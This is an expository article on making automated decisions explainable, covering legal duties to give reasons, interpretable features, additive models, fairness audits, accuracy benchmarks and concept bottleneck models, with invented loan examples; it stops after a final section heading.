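# Making Machine-Learning Decisions Explainable After the Fact: Interpretable Features, Decision Records and Proxy Models

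## What does explaining an automated decision require?

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to decide, or help decide, whom they lend to, hire or investigate. Explaining such a decision after somebody disputes it means establishing which information led to it and whether different information would have changed the result. Engineers can rarely add this ability once a dispute arises, because it depends on what they fed the model, what they stored when it ran, and whether an outsider can test the system or a stand-in for it.

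An invented loan application shows the parts of such a system. The applicant earns 31,000 a year, has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.42 (42% of income, about 13,000 a year, goes on debt repayments) and made two late payments in the last 24 months. The lender refuses the application using a *model*, a mathematical procedure that turns facts about an applicant into a prediction. Each fact it uses is a *feature*, so this model has three. How much a late payment counts is determined by *training* rather than by an engineer. In training, an algorithm uses past borrowers' records to adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions match, as closely as possible, which borrowers repaid. For a new applicant, the model produces a *score*, here an estimate of the risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose score exceeds a *threshold*.

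The threshold is easy to forget because the lender sets it outside the model. If the lender lowered it last month to cut losses, an identical applicant may have got the loan six weeks ago, and examining the three features won't explain the difference.

### What an explanation should answer

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, started from what the law already demands of people who make decisions. They were a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard, and they revised the paper in 2019. They found little consistency in when American law requires reasons: a judge must explain a criminal sentence, while nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. They found much more consistency in what an explanation has to contain. It should let an observer tell how far a particular input influenced or settled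 the outcome, which means answering at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The answers can differ. Suppose the two late payments raised the applicant's risk score, but the score would have been above the threshold for refusal even without them. A list of main factors would rightly include the late payments, but an applicant who saw only that list might spend two years paying every bill on time and be refused again. Asking whether a clean record would have changed the decision shows that it would not have. Comparing cases can reveal a different problem. A bank may properly give income great weight, but if it does so for one applicant and gives income little weight for another in nearly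 the same position, something is wrong that neither file shows by itself.

A lender can explain a decision without publishing its code. Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish explanation from transparency by noting that a loan officer can give reasons for a decision without describing the signals in their neurons. An auditor can study a lender's system by varying the inputs and watching the outputs, which lets the lender keep its trade secrets. In a *counterfactual test* for whether race affected a loan decision, the auditor resubmits the application with only the race changed. If the decision changes, race affected it.

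Most real cases are less clear-cut than that example, which works only when race is one of the inputs. If a lender leaves race out, the auditor has nothing to change, but the model may still use race indirectly through a *proxy variable*, a feature that carries information about another attribute. The paper warns that shopping patterns can reveal age, gender and social position. An unchanged decision is therefore much weaker evidence in the lender's favor than it seems, though a changed one is still good evidence against it.

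### Checking an explanation against the system

This account relies on two technical ideas. A *local explanation* covers one decision rather than the system's behaviour in general, because the reasons vary from person to person. One application may be rejected because of payment history and another because of low income. *Counterfactual faithfulness* means that the explanation should still hold when the facts change. An applicant who is told that income was decisive, and who then earns more, can reasonably expect a different answer. This requirement covers only related situations. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should also apply to a similar patient who is somewhat less frail, but it need not apply to a young cancer patient.

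Even with three features, "changing a factor" needs a careful definition. If the applicant's income rises to 36,000 and the debts stay the same, the debt-to-income ratio falls to about 0.36. An auditor who edits only the income field and leaves the ratio at 0.42 has described a different person, who pays about 15,000 a year on debts, and the model's output for that person doesn't answer the applicant's question.

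Doshi-Velez and colleagues define faithfulness so that an auditor can measure it. The lender's system takes an input $x$, here the three features, and produces a prediction $\hat{y}$, which its designers hope will match the real outcome $y$. A separate explanation system produces a readable rule $e_x$ for this one case. The rule takes the same input and makes its own prediction, $\tilde{y}$. The rule is locally faithful if $\tilde{y}$ and $\hat{y}$ agree under small changes to $x$. The test doesn't use the real outcome $y$, so a rule can be perfectly faithful to a system that is wrong about the borrower.

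With $n$ altered copies of the application, $x_1$ to $x_n$, the agreement (its *fidelity*) is a simple proportion:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of copies for which } e_x(x_i) = \hat{y}(x_i)}{n}$$

Suppose a lender's explanation is "refused because the debt-to-income ratio is above 0.40". An auditor makes 200 altered copies of the application, runs each through both this rule and the system, and finds that the two agree on 184, or 92%. The auditor then examines the other 16. If all of them have incomes above 34,000 and the system approves them despite their debts, the rule has left out something about income.

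The proportion depends heavily on which copies the auditor makes, and the paper does not specify how small a "small" change must be. If all the copies are so close to the original that the system refuses every one, the rule "refuse everybody" scores 100% but explains nothing. Some copies must therefore differ enough from the original to cross the threshold for approval.

An auditor can also measure the share of all decisions for which the explanation system is faithful. The paper suggests that regulators could require explanations for some proportion of cases, or in certain contexts, and so leave the system free to use more complicated logic for the few cases that need it. But those few cases are probably the unusual applicants, on whom the model had the least data, and they might well have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

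### Why a machine needs preparation

The paper's most important argument for anyone building such a system is that they must decide at the design stage whether it will be able to explain its decisions later. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still supply them a year later, when the patient sues. People form and keep the material for an explanation as they decide, or at least the law assumes they do, so a court can wait until somebody asks before weighing whether an explanation is worth the trouble. An AI system stores no information about its decisions unless somebody designs it to, and deleting the data saves storage and protects privacy. Builders who ignore the question have therefore in effect decided against later explanation.

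Explaining an automated decision first requires terms that people understand. A loan model's features can already mean something to the applicant, but many systems take in pixels, sensor readings or tens of thousands of entries from medical files, where a doctor would speak of sepsis or hypertension. Somebody has to list these *concepts*, the human-named properties that people will want explanations to use. The system then needs training examples that contain both the raw data and the concepts, so that it can learn to identify the concepts from the data. The operator also has to store enough about each decision for somebody to reconstruct and probe it later.

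A machine that has all this is in some ways a better witness than a person. People are notoriously inaccurate about why they did things, and social pressure shapes what they are willing to admit. A system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and nobody needs to shield it from public opinion as the law shields juries. (Outsiders may still need to see inside it to check that the stored data are what the operator claims.)

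Preparing explanations in advance is not enough when a factor's relevance emerges only in litigation. Suppose the refused applicant sues, arguing that the lender treats older people worse. The model did not use age as a feature, and the lender never recorded it. A loan officer could at least answer questions about age in court, truthfully or not, but the model cannot refine its explanation without new data. Nobody can search the lender's files for stand-ins for age either, without knowing applicants' ages.

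Doshi-Velez and colleagues list several second-best options for when a term needed for an explanation is missing. Courts, which have long experience with missing evidence, can draw inferences against the party that could have supplied it or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. An expert may be able to train a proxy for the missing term quickly, and this is easier if the designers built the system to be updated. The two sides may also agree on an acceptable proxy, perhaps through a third party, or agree to judge the system by some means other than explanation.

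The paper concludes from this that builders have to collect data on race and age to show that their system does not discriminate by either. It argues that the law should allow that collection and confine the data to testing. The EU has since moved some way towards this. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, widens an existing permission to process sensitive personal data where detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it. The permission now covers companies and agencies that use AI systems as well as those that build them, and it extends to systems outside the high-risk category. The regulation creates no duty to look for bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so a lender can still choose not to check for it.

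### Statistics and proofs

Explanation is one of several ways to hold a system to account, and sometimes a poor one. Another is statistical evidence about the system's results, for example that an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, or that a lender approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in such statistics. This method suits problems where people can define a bad outcome precisely and can accept waiting until some have happened. It cannot establish whether a lender wronged a particular applicant, because even a lender with an exemplary record may have refused that person over a typing error in the income field.

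Mathematical guarantees are stronger and rarer. People trust encryption because of proofs, and a lottery is fair if it follows its procedure, whatever numbers it draws. The paper treats a guarantee as the gold standard when somebody can state both the problem and the solution completely. Explanation is for the remaining problems, which nobody has fully specified and whose inputs may be wrong. Lending is one of these, because "lend to those who deserve it" is far from a complete specification and an applicant's file may contain errors.

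Making a system explainable takes engineering work, though, which burdens small companies most, and a lender may replace an accurate model with a worse one that is easier to defend. The paper would not require explanations from a toaster, but it would accept slightly lower accuracy in a loan system that could then be checked for discrimination. It generally recommends asking AI systems for the same explanations that the law asks of people in the same position, and revisiting that standard as evidence comes in, because it had little data on the actual burdens.

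### What the law gives the applicant

An applicant in the EU has the strongest legal position under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers disputed for years whether that amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

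A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract at 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought the agency should give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

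The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, including which of the person's data it used, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and the company must meet it however complex the system is. The judges added that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is very close to the Harvard group's counterfactual question. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

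That reading still stands, though the GDPR is under revision. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft of the governments' text dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22, the GDPR's main safeguard on automated decisions. The agreed position would let companies treat access requests as excessive if they can demonstrate an abusive intention on the requester's part, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

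Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further in one respect, because it covers decisions that someone takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It should therefore still apply when a loan officer signs off on the score. The person affected can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right.

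It is doubtful that anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the July amendment left Article 86 in place but postponed the rules that determine which of the listed systems count as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley includes credit among the uses affected. Because Article 86 depends on that classification, it probably has little force before then. Systems already in service by that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An applicant whom a lender refuses today should rely on the GDPR.

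American law is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit has to state its reasons. The statement "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", according to the rule as quoted in The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. The responsible agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this holds even when a complex algorithm makes the reasons hard to identify. The circular was guidance, so the statute and the rule stayed in place when the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* covers the changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, and refusal notices are not among them. One change does affect the choice between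 statistics and explanation. The rule no longer recognises claims based on a lending policy's unequal effects, so the reasons for the individual refusal now matter more.

An American-style notice gives the applicant the main factors, such as "debt-to-income ratio too high", but need not say what ratio would have been low enough. Applicants have no clear right in either America or Europe to learn why a similar person got the loan. The closest thing is the list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert wanted, and if the company objects that the list contains other people's data, a court or regulator has to see it first.

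## Which features can people understand, and what accuracy do they cost?

A refusal notice that cites a high debt-to-income ratio helps only an applicant who knows what that ratio is. Explanations describe decisions in terms of the model's features, so even a simple model is of little use to people who can't understand its features.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) drew this lesson in *The Need for Interpretable Features* from building and explaining machine-learning systems in five fields. Their clearest case is child-welfare screening, where social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear regression gave the screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. This is one of the simplest kinds of learned model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

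The model had over 400 features, though. People had chosen them by hand and labelled them in ordinary language, which would make them "interpretable" by most researchers' standards. When the team showed screeners how much each feature had contributed to a score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves. Screeners struggled with "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and they couldn't see what food aid had to do with abuse. One expert noticed that missing birth dates for two parents significantly lowered the risk score, something the expert "can't imagine is protective".

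A better label would fix the sibling feature but not the one about missing birth dates, which is clearly worded but has no obvious connection with risk. Zytek and colleagues therefore split "interpretable" into several properties. The loan examples here are invented.

| Property | What it requires | A loan feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the users know | "x12" |
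| Human-worded | The phrasing that users find most natural | "home owner is FALSE", for a tenant |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that people can reason about | The logarithm of income |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe that it relates to the outcome | The number of letters in the street name |
| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | An income that the software filled in and did not mark |
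| Simulatable | Enough detail for the user to recompute the value | "Payment trend", with no formula |

Features can also be *abstract concepts*, which merge several measurements into an idea that users already have. An online course might combine hours of video watched and homework attempts into "participation". (Some systems compute concepts from images or text, which is harder.)

Engineers mostly want a feature to be *predictive*, meaning that it correlates with the outcome, and *model-ready*, meaning that it is in the form that gives the most accurate predictions. A feature can be predictive without being meaningful. The missing birth dates may be an example, perhaps because the agency holds few records about those families.

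Users also differ in what they need. Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years of experience, worked with the team on predicting complications after heart surgery. They often found the original pulse signal more useful than its average. Security analysts preferred the raw network logs to the statistics the model computed from them.

The team based the taxonomy on its own projects and doesn't claim it is complete. Other researchers don't seem to have done much better. The team reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found a definition or measure in only 30. Only one paper had measured interpretability in a user study. It is still unclear how much each property improves people's decisions.

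### Making features unreadable, and reversing it

Many learning algorithms work better when all features have a similar scale, so engineers *standardise* them. They subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose the lender's past applicants earned 38,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 14,000. The applicant's income of 31,000 becomes

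$$\frac{31{,}000 - 38{,}000}{14{,}000} = -0.5$$

Nobody can use an explanation that begins "your income of −0.5". The system can easily convert this value back to an income by multiplying by 14,000 and adding 38,000, provided it has kept those two numbers from the model's training. If an engineer recalculates them from this year's applicants, the converted income will be wrong.

*One-hot encoding* causes the kind of wording that confused the screeners. Suppose the lender also asks whether applicants own, rent or live with family. A regression can't multiply a weight by the word "rent", so engineers replace the question with three yes-or-no columns. The explanation for a tenant may have three lines, including "owns: no" and "lives with family: no". To reverse the encoding, the system finds the column that contains "yes", displays "housing: rents", and adds the three contributions together.

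Other steps destroy information. If engineers combine income and the debt ratio into one number, many different applicants will share the same value, and no formula can recover the originals. Replacing exact incomes with bands has the same effect. Software often fills missing values with an average, and a filled-in 38,000 looks like a real income. The satellite operators in Zytek's fifth project, who were checking sensor signals for anomalies, wanted to know which values were real. The software can show this only if it sets a flag when it fills a gap. Storing the original values next to the model-ready ones is therefore the safe approach.

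Some of the conversions that Zytek and colleagues suggest do more than reverse the engineers' work. Screeners had too many numbers to absorb, so the display could add up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse and show one total. The total is easier to read, but it makes the explanation slightly less faithful to the model because it hides any difference in how the model weights the three types.

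### A score that people can add up

A linear regression has another weakness, which is that every feature has the same effect along its whole range. The step from no late payments to one has to count exactly as much as the step from five to six. An *additive model* keeps the adding-up but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

$$g(\hat{y}) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

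$\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of default, and the intercept $h_0$ is a starting value that is the same for everybody. Each $h_i$ is a curve that converts the value of one feature into points. Each $h_{ij}$ is a surface for a pair of features, which the model needs if, say, a high debt ratio adds more risk when income is low. Most additive models use only a few pairs. The function $g$ converts probabilities to a scale on which points can sensibly be added. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually the log-odds, $\ln(\hat{y}/(1-\hat{y}))$, which is 0 at a probability of one half.

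*FlagGAM* (2026) traces this family to work by Hastie and Tibshirani in 1987 and lists several newer versions, some of which learn the curves with neural networks. The best known is probably Microsoft Research's *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which learns the curves with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number.

EBM training starts by giving everybody the same score. The algorithm then fits a very short tree, using income alone, to the errors that remain. The tree might be "below 28,000, add 0.6; otherwise, subtract 0.2". The algorithm adds only a small fraction of that correction to the model, does the same with the debt ratio and then with late payments, and returns to income. It repeats this cycle many times, often thousands. Because each step is tiny and the algorithm cycles through the features, it tends to split an effect between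 two overlapping features instead of assigning it all to one.

Each income tree is a step function of income. The algorithm adds these trees together to get the income curve, which is a step function with many finer steps. The trees are then no longer needed, because the model is now a lookup table for each feature. The algorithm also estimates which pairs of features would most reduce the remaining error, keeps a limited number of them, and fits them with short trees that can split on both features.

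Ordinary boosted trees, such as the widely used XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, correct errors in the same gradual way. But each tree can combine many features, so the model can't be separated into one curve per feature.

For the applicant with an income of 31,000, suppose the lender's additive model has no pair terms and gives these values:

| Term | Two late payments | No late payments |
|---|---|---|
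| Intercept | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Income | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Late payments | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Sum (log-odds) | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Probability of default | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.5 | Refuse | Approve |

Inverting $g$ gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$. Late payments are the largest factor, and without them the lender would have approved the loan. But if the debt ratio had contributed 0.7 more, the sum without late payments would have been +0.1, and the lender would still have rejected the loan.

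Removing the late payments lowers the sum by 1.1, although their contribution was only +0.9. An EBM shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, so the +0.9 is measured relative to an average borrower. The drop of 1.1 is the difference between the applicant and somebody who always paid on time.

The curves also show how low the ratio would have to be, which an American refusal notice can leave out. The sum has to fall by 0.5 to reach the threshold, so the lender can look up the ratio at which the ratio's term drops from +0.5 to zero. If the applicant's income were higher, the lender would have to look up the terms for both income and the ratio again, because the ratio would fall too.

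*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) correctly describes such explanations of single decisions as exact. They have 100% fidelity by construction because they are the model's own arithmetic. They may not be exact about borrowers, however. When income and the debt ratio move together in the data, a retrained model might divide their shared effect differently and predict almost the same things. A pair term also involves two features, so anyone who lists the main factors has to decide where to put it. A model with 400 features would have 400 curves, and the screeners found their regression confusing even though it was already additive and its curves were straight lines.

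### Protected attributes and their proxies

The lender's model has no data on ethnicity and no curve for it, but a curve for another feature can still affect ethnic groups differently. Suppose the lender adds a feature for the applicant's district. Past borrowers in the northern district defaulted more often, so the curve adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for applicants who live there and 0 for everybody else. If 60% of applicants from one ethnic group live in that district, compared with 20% of other applicants, the curve adds an average of 0.24 to that group's log-odds and 0.08 to the others', a difference of 0.16.

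Deleting a protected attribute can even make a model rely more on proxies for it. If ethnicity was related to repayment in the lender's past data, perhaps because one group had received worse loan terms, training without ethnicity shifts part of its effect onto the district.

Calculating the 0.16 required the two percentages, and nobody can know those without knowing which applicants belong to the group. This is the practical reason for measuring an attribute that the model must not use. Once an auditor has it, an additive model is unusually easy to examine. If $\bar{s}_A$ and $\bar{s}_B$ are the average log-odds in two groups, then without pair terms

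$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \sum_i \left(\bar{h}_{i,A} - \bar{h}_{i,B}\right)$$

where $\bar{h}_{i,A}$ is the average contribution of feature $i$ in group A. The gap splits exactly into one part per feature (pair terms simply add more parts), so the auditor can see how much of it comes from the district and how much from income.

A gap alone doesn't show that the model uses the attribute, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin explains in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018). Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in all the datasets she has used, so a rule based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well while misdescribing how the model makes them. The gap also doesn't settle whether the lender may use the district, which depends partly on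 whether the district predicts default within each group. Testing this requires the attribute too.

Collecting ethnicity is legally sensitive in the EU because the GDPR places it among the *special categories* of personal data, along with health, religion and political opinions. Age and sex are not on that list. A new Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaces the narrower Article 10(5), widens the permission to process such data to detect and correct bias. The text in the Official Journal covers bias likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. One example in the text is scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can effectively shut some groups out of public services.

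The lender has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the lender documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The lender deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
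- Its records state why the processing was strictly necessary.

In January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities asked that processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports, and the final text keeps that standard. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force.

These conditions protect applicants' privacy but can make decisions harder to explain later. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties excludes independent auditors, who may have to send the lender tests to run. Because the lender must delete the data, it may be gone by the time a refused applicant sues. The lender could keep its test results, such as the 0.24 and the 0.08, but nobody could then check them against the original data.

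### Do readable models predict worse?

Rudin argues that complex methods often predict no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features, which would include most loan files, once people have prepared the data well. Many engineers assume that understandable features make a model less accurate, but she calls this a myth for such data. She also objects to comparing methods on a fixed dataset, because in practice people look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data, fix them and train again. A readable model makes those mistakes easier to find.

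Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The project's most accurate models used only a few meaningful features.

She also compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict new arrests, with three rules that an algorithm learned. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, yet the two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence that complexity doesn't guarantee accuracy, but weaker evidence about machine learning,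 because experts designed COMPAS by hand. However, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a later, broader comparison of 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053. It ranks methods by *Elo*, the rating system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, has 1,000 points with default settings. When each model was tuned and several versions of it were averaged, the EBM reached 1,292 and LightGBM 1,532, so LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four in five datasets.

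*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer leaderboard, with 99 entries, for the same 51 datasets. Many of the entries are *tabular foundation models*, neural networks trained on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. Such a network takes the lender's past cases as input along with the new case, and predicts the new case's outcome without training on the lender's data. The linear, EBM and boosted-tree entries below are tuned and averaged, while the two foundation models use default settings.

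| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |

The boosted-tree figures seem reliable. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developers, gives Elo ratings of 1,382 for tuned CatBoost and 1,362 for tuned LightGBM, both within ten points of the corresponding entries in Cheng and colleagues' table. Elo ratings depend on which other methods are included, so the smaller gap between the EBM and LightGBM in 2026 doesn't mean that EBMs have improved.

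How often LightGBM beats the EBM depends a lot on the task. It should win on nearly nine in ten regression datasets, where the goal is to predict a quantity such as a house price, and on about two in three classification datasets, where the goal is to predict a category, such as whether somebody will default.

Elo reflects how often a method wins, but not by how much. Cheng and colleagues also report how far each method's error is, on average, from the best method's error on each dataset. For classification, these averages imply that the EBM's error is roughly 3 to 4% higher than LightGBM's and 16 to 17% higher than TabPFN-3.5's. Suppose LightGBM compared 100 pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, and correctly identified the riskier borrower in 80 of them. As a rough conversion, the EBM would be correct in about 79 pairs and TabPFN-3.5 in about 82.

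So *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* overstates the accuracy of EBMs when it describes them as comparable to XGBoost, at least for teams that tune their models. The comparison is more reasonable with default settings. On classification, the untuned EBM scores 1,245, above XGBoost at 1,225 and LightGBM at 1,185, though well below CatBoost at 1,377. The tuned EBM's score of 1,302 comes from averaging several EBMs, which makes it harder to draw one exact set of curves. Without that extra averaging, the tuned EBM scores 1,268.

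These benchmarks leave Rudin's main argument largely untested. TabArena uses each dataset as provided, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that further work on the features could change the ranking. Rudin expects readable models to prove useful in that work. TabArena also uses datasets that suit a random split into training and test cases, whereas a lender trains a model on past applicants and uses it to decide about future ones. Cheng and colleagues report results on a second benchmark that includes splits by time, but the classification table for that benchmark has no EBM.

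Still, her claim was easier to defend in 2018, when the main rivals were boosted trees and the neural networks of the day. Foundation models lead by too much to dismiss, and they have no fitted curves to inspect. Researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) credits GAMformer (2024) as the first foundation model to produce an additive model's curves in a single pass.

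Some people knowingly accept lower accuracy for a model they can explain. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, gave cost experts at a German carmaker several versions of their usual task, estimating what a new product will cost. Boosted trees were more accurate but harder to explain, and in most situations the experts preferred a linear regression or a comparison with similar past products. Explainability mattered more to them early in development, when projects were unpredictable, and when the estimate was far from the target cost. These experts had to defend their figures to colleagues, somewhat as loan officers do, but they were choosing a tool for themselves. A lender that chooses a less accurate model also affects applicants, some of whom it will wrongly refuse.

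Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability often disappears once people specify where and why they will use a model. Either some model is both accurate and interpretable enough, or one option is clearly better for gaining knowledge. This approach seems less promising for lending, where people disagree about the model's purpose. The lender mainly wants fewer defaults, while a refused applicant wants reasons they can check.

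A lender can measure its own trade-off by training a readable additive model and a boosted-tree or foundation model on its older loans, then testing them on its newer ones. It can count how many more defaults the additive model would have missed and how many more good borrowers it would have refused. Rudin accepts that opaque models are useful as a baseline, even for high-stakes decisions.

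## Can a system that reads images or text decide through named concepts?

An additive model needs features that somebody has already recorded as numbers or categories, such as the entries on a loan form. If the lender also asks for a letter from the applicant's employer, a neural network receives it as thousands of pixels or word fragments. An additive model's curve for one of those pixels would not explain the decision.

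A *concept bottleneck model* avoids this problem by deciding in two steps. The first part of the model reads the letter and fills in a short list of concepts that people chose in advance, such as "permanent contract". The second part receives only that list and makes the decision. Researchers had tried the idea on faces and animals by 2009, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its current name and a simple method. The method resizes one layer of an ordinary neural network to have one unit per concept, then trains each unit to match people's labels for that concept.

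### Correcting one concept

The first part, $g$, turns the raw input $x$ into predicted concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The second part, $f$, turns these concepts into a prediction $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. Suppose the lender chose three concepts and $f$ is a weighted sum that gives the log-odds of default, as in the additive model. For each concept, $g$ gives a value between 0 (no) and 1 (yes).

| | Weight | Model's value | Contribution | After correction |
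|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +1.60 | +1.60 |
| Permanent contract | −1.5 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −1.50 |
| Salary matches the application | −0.8 | 0.95 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Over two years in the job | −0.6 | 0.80 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Sum (log-odds) | | | +0.21 | −1.14 |
| Probability of default | | | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.5 | | | Refuse | Approve |

The letter calls the job "of indefinite duration", and the model did not recognise this as a permanent contract. A loan officer who sees the 0.10 and reads the letter can change the value to 1. The second part then recalculates, and the lender approves the loan. Researchers call this correction an *intervention*. It also works as a counterfactual test, because it shows that the lender would have approved the loan if the model had recognised the contract as permanent.

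Koh and colleagues point out that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. So the table doesn't show that a permanent contract makes anyone more likely to repay.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example must include the letter, people's answers for each concept, and whether the borrower defaulted. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using this information.

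- In *independent* training, the first part learns to predict the concepts from letters, and the second part learns to predict defaults from people's answers. The second part never encounters the first part's mistakes, so it is unprepared for them in use.
- In *sequential* training, the second part learns from the first part's outputs instead. If the first part often misses permanent contracts, the second part can learn to give a low value less weight. But a corrected value is then slightly unlike anything it trained on.
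- In *joint* training, both parts learn together, and the algorithm can adjust the concepts themselves if that improves the final prediction. This tends to help accuracy, but the values may drift away from their names.

Joint training minimises

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong final predictions and each $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values for concept $j$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. At zero, the model is an ordinary neural network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning.

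The 2020 experiments used two datasets. In one, models graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, based on ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces. In the other, they identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, based on 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | X-rays: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
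| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it raised the error rate on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. On the X-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. When the researchers pasted the birds onto unfamiliar backgrounds, the bottleneck models got 48 to 50% wrong, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

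Correcting just two X-ray concepts to their true values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When the researchers corrected all ten, the independent model did best, as expected from its training.

These corrections came from the dataset's labels, though, and a busy loan officer correcting concepts by hand will make more mistakes. The bird labels were also unusually consistent. If most crows in the data had black wings, the researchers labelled every crow that way. A network could therefore score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow and inferring its wing colour from the species, whereas the bottleneck is supposed to make it infer the species from features such as wing colour.

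When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with a very small $\lambda$, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly worse.

### What else a concept value can carry

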